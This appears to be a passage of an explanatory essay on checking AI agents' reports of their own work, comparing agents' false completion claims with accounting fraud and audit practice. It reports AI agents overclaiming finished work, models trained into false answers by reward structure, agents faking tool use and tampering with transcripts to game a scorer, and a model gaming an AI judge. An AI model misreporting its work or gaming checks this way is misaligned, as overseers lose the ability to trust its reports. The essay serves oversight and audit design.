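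A clean log's value as evidence depends on how often false reports come with one, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Some honest errors produce a clean log nearly every time. If an agent misunderstands a request and refunds the wrong 400 customers, its log will show 400 successful refunds, which makes it about as useless for catching the mistake as an invented log.

Intent affects how much checking is worth paying for. Suppose a reviewer has a clean log and can consult the outside record for $5. If all false reports are honest errors, the check catches one about 2.3% of the time, so it is worth paying for when an undetected false report would cost more than about $220. If all false reports come with invented logs, that threshold falls to about $50. If a mistake would cost $20, the check isn't worth $5 in either case, and the reviewer can reasonably accept the log.

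### Training that rewards a convincing report

An agent's false reports may result from its training rather than from random mistakes or an intent to deceive. During training, a grader scores a model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader reads only the final report, an agent that falsely claims to have finished the job can score as well as one that did finish it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this matters most on long or tedious tasks, where doing the work takes a lot of effort and claiming to have done it takes almost none. A grader might even score an honest admission of incomplete work below a false claim, and training would then discourage such admissions.

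*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a simple version of this in small language models. In one task, a model had to decide whether a short program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it earned a reward only if it also supplied an input and a checker confirmed that the program failed on it. If it answered "correct", it earned a reward without any check, even when the program was buggy. For each problem, the training method sampled eight answers and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

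Before this training, one of the models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a proven bug and an answer of "correct" each earn one point, trying to prove a bug in a buggy program earns 0.735 points on average, while falsely calling the program correct always earns one. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would stay honest only if its success rate, multiplied by the reward for a proven bug, exceeded the reward for answering "correct", which is not checked. For this model, a proven bug would have to earn more than about 1.36 points.

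The prediction held up fairly well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. A run counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where the unchecked answer was false. Both code models collapsed at a ratio of 0.95 and stayed honest at 2. Even above 1, some runs at first became less honest, because the models were also rewarded for answering "correct" when a program really was correct. This pushed them towards giving that answer everywhere until they had learned those cases. Too large a reward for finding bugs had the opposite effect, and at a ratio of 3 the two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

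The checker helped by rewarding the model for getting better at its job. In a set of logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a working checker recovered from an early fall in honesty and ended between 68% and 85% honest. In four comparison runs, the reward for the honest answer was random but equal on average at the start, and all four collapsed.

After one model collapsed in the logic task, the researchers could still read the right answer from its internal activity with a simple statistical test fitted before the training. The model's false answers therefore didn't result only from missing information. But the test doesn't show that the model used this information when it answered, let alone that it meant to mislead anyone.

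These results show that a reward can cause false claims without any human-like motive. They are weaker evidence about today's commercial agents, which are far larger than the models in the study (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers also deliberately rewarded the false answer, and the models only had to assert it, not invent evidence for it.

AI systems have also invented evidence in a few cases. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game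 a test. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool use. Faking tool use in a transcript is close to forging documents for an auditor, although a hacking test is an unusual setting.

It is harder to show that such rewards explain ordinary false reports. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause, and they also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing a task from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. OpenAI blamed its graders for false claims by its o3 model, but that is the company's own account. Persuasive wording does not always fool a grader, either. In a test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive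 answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well either. If agents had lost track of a few files, false claims of a complete review should have been most common when the review was nearly complete. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. More capable models within the same family were no more honest about unfinished reviews. A learned habit of reporting completion fits these findings better than carelessness, though it could have come from either kind of training.

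### The dispute over the word "deception"

Guo and colleagues call false reports of this kind "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. They define it as a final report that indicates success when the record of the agent's actions shows failure. In their view, the agent exploits the fact that the user can see only the report, and they say they do not mean a "maliciously learned policy".

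An honest mistake can satisfy this definition. An agent that misreads an error message as a success and reports success has produced the same mismatch. Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by using the word "overclaiming", which requires no judgment about intent, and Yang and colleagues refer to "unfaithful" reports. These terms seem better suited to what the studies measured. "Deception" is more defensible for some individual cases, such as an agent that recorded finding no dose for a drug and then gave the user one.

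A reviewer deciding whether to accept a piece of work can ignore this dispute, because the customer is still owed a refund whatever the agent meant. The dispute matters more to the people who have to fix the agent, because clearer tool messages may help an agent that misreads results but will not help much if training has taught it that admitting failure lowers its score.

The difference between fraud and error also matters for predicting what happens after a check improves. A forger looks for a way around the new check, whereas an ordinary error stays the same. An agent may not adapt to a check during a single task, but later versions can if the check's results feed into their training rewards. Brown and colleagues cite research in which AI verifiers became less robust as developers trained models against them. A company that uses the same verifier to train its agents and to approve their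 work should therefore expect it to become less reliable over time.

### Reruns, copies and shared errors

Reviewers of AI agents have some advantages over auditors. Nobody could repeat the events at Parmalat in 1999 to see whether its finance department would forge the same letter again, but a developer can give an agent the same task twenty times and count the false reports. The developer can also change one instruction and compare the results. Sometimes an agent's settings explain its behaviour. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 did not delegate work unless asked to, and they cite a bug report in which a user attributes this to a hidden instruction in Anthropic's coding program.

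Rerunning an agent provides evidence of how it tends to behave, but can't show what happened earlier, such as whether a particular customer received a refund. On a live system, the rerun might issue the refund again. The agent may also behave differently if it detects a test. Developers can reduce this problem by making tests look like ordinary work, for much the same reason that auditors count inventory without warning.

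Copies of an agent can all make the same mistake, a problem that audits rarely have. A shop might split its refunds among 50 copies of the same model, each handling eight customers. If the model tends to mistake "request accepted" for "refund paid", all 50 may do so and send matching reports. Their agreement would add little evidence beyond a single report. But a reviewer who finds the mistake in one report knows to look for it in the other 49.

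A checker built on the agent's own model has the same weakness. In the example where all the errors were honest, 200 false reports passed with clean logs. Suppose a second model reads each log and accepts 95% of the true reports and, if its mistakes are independent of the agent's, only 20% of the false ones. It would then accept about 40 false reports, and the chance that an accepted report is false would fall to about 0.5%. If the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding and accepts all 200, that chance is 2.4%, no better than before.

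How often this happens in practice is unclear. Brown and colleagues noticed that, when the two models acted as judges, a false note from a supposed expert misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 less often than it misled Claude Opus 4.7 on two sets of tasks where Sonnet 4.6 had also done the original work. They considered this consistent with a model favouring its own output. This is weak evidence because the two judges may differ in other ways and the experiment measured resistance to a note, not shared mistakes. Using a different model as the judge is sensible but may not be enough. Sun and colleagues' verifier relied on an agent's own copy of a database, so it needed different evidence more than a different model.

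### An agent that bears no penalty

According to *AS 2401*, three conditions are generally present when people commit fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to justify the act to themselves. An agent's write access clearly corresponds to opportunity, and the rewards used in training resemble an incentive. Self-justification has no clear counterpart, but a reviewer does not need one, because an agent can produce a false report whether or not it has a reason that makes sense to a person.

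Audits also prevent some fraud by making people afraid of getting caught. The IAASB's revised fraud standard, ISA 240 (Revised), refers to deterrence through "the likelihood of detection and punishment". Peregrine's founder received a fifty-year prison sentence, and Price Waterhouse had to pay penalties over Satyam. An AI agent doesn't face fines or the loss of a licence. Checking one report in fifty might keep an employee honest about the other 49, but it will not change an agent's behaviour unless someone uses the results to retrain it or change its instructions. The companies that build and use agents can be penalised, so deterrence has to work through them.

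In other ways, agents are easier to deal with than fraudsters. Asking a forger to be honest achieves little, but telling agents not to guess and to report problems reduced false reports in Guo and colleagues' tests, although the researchers considered the reductions limited. Agents may also withdraw claims when challenged. Yang and colleagues collected 297 cases in which a coding agent admitted that a claim was wrong or corrected it after a user objected, whereas Wasendorf responded with another forgery when Peregrine's bank reported the true balance. An admission still needs checking, since language models sometimes give in to a confident challenger who is wrong.

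### Which precautions depend on intent

A reviewer needs evidence that the agent could not have written, whether the agent is deceptive or simply mistaken. A mistaken agent can copy its mistake into the summary, the log and the customer database as thoroughly as a forger would. The reviewer also needs an independent list of what the agent was supposed to do, because an agent that overlooks 12 customers will leave them out of its own list too. If the agent's account conflicts with the system of record, the reviewer should follow the record until outside evidence shows that the record is wrong. EY did the opposite at Wirecard in 2016, which would have been a poor choice even if the company's accountant had been honestly confused.

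Auditors also take precautions that make sense mainly against an opponent that adapts. They look for secret links between a company and its bank, examine documents for signs of forgery and arrive unannounced. Similar precautions would usually waste effort on an ordinary agent fixing a low-stakes bug. They become worthwhile if the agent can edit its own transcript, if it has information about how the reviewer will score it, or if its developers used the same check to train it. A reviewer can find out whether any of these conditions holds without deciding whether the agent is capable of lying.
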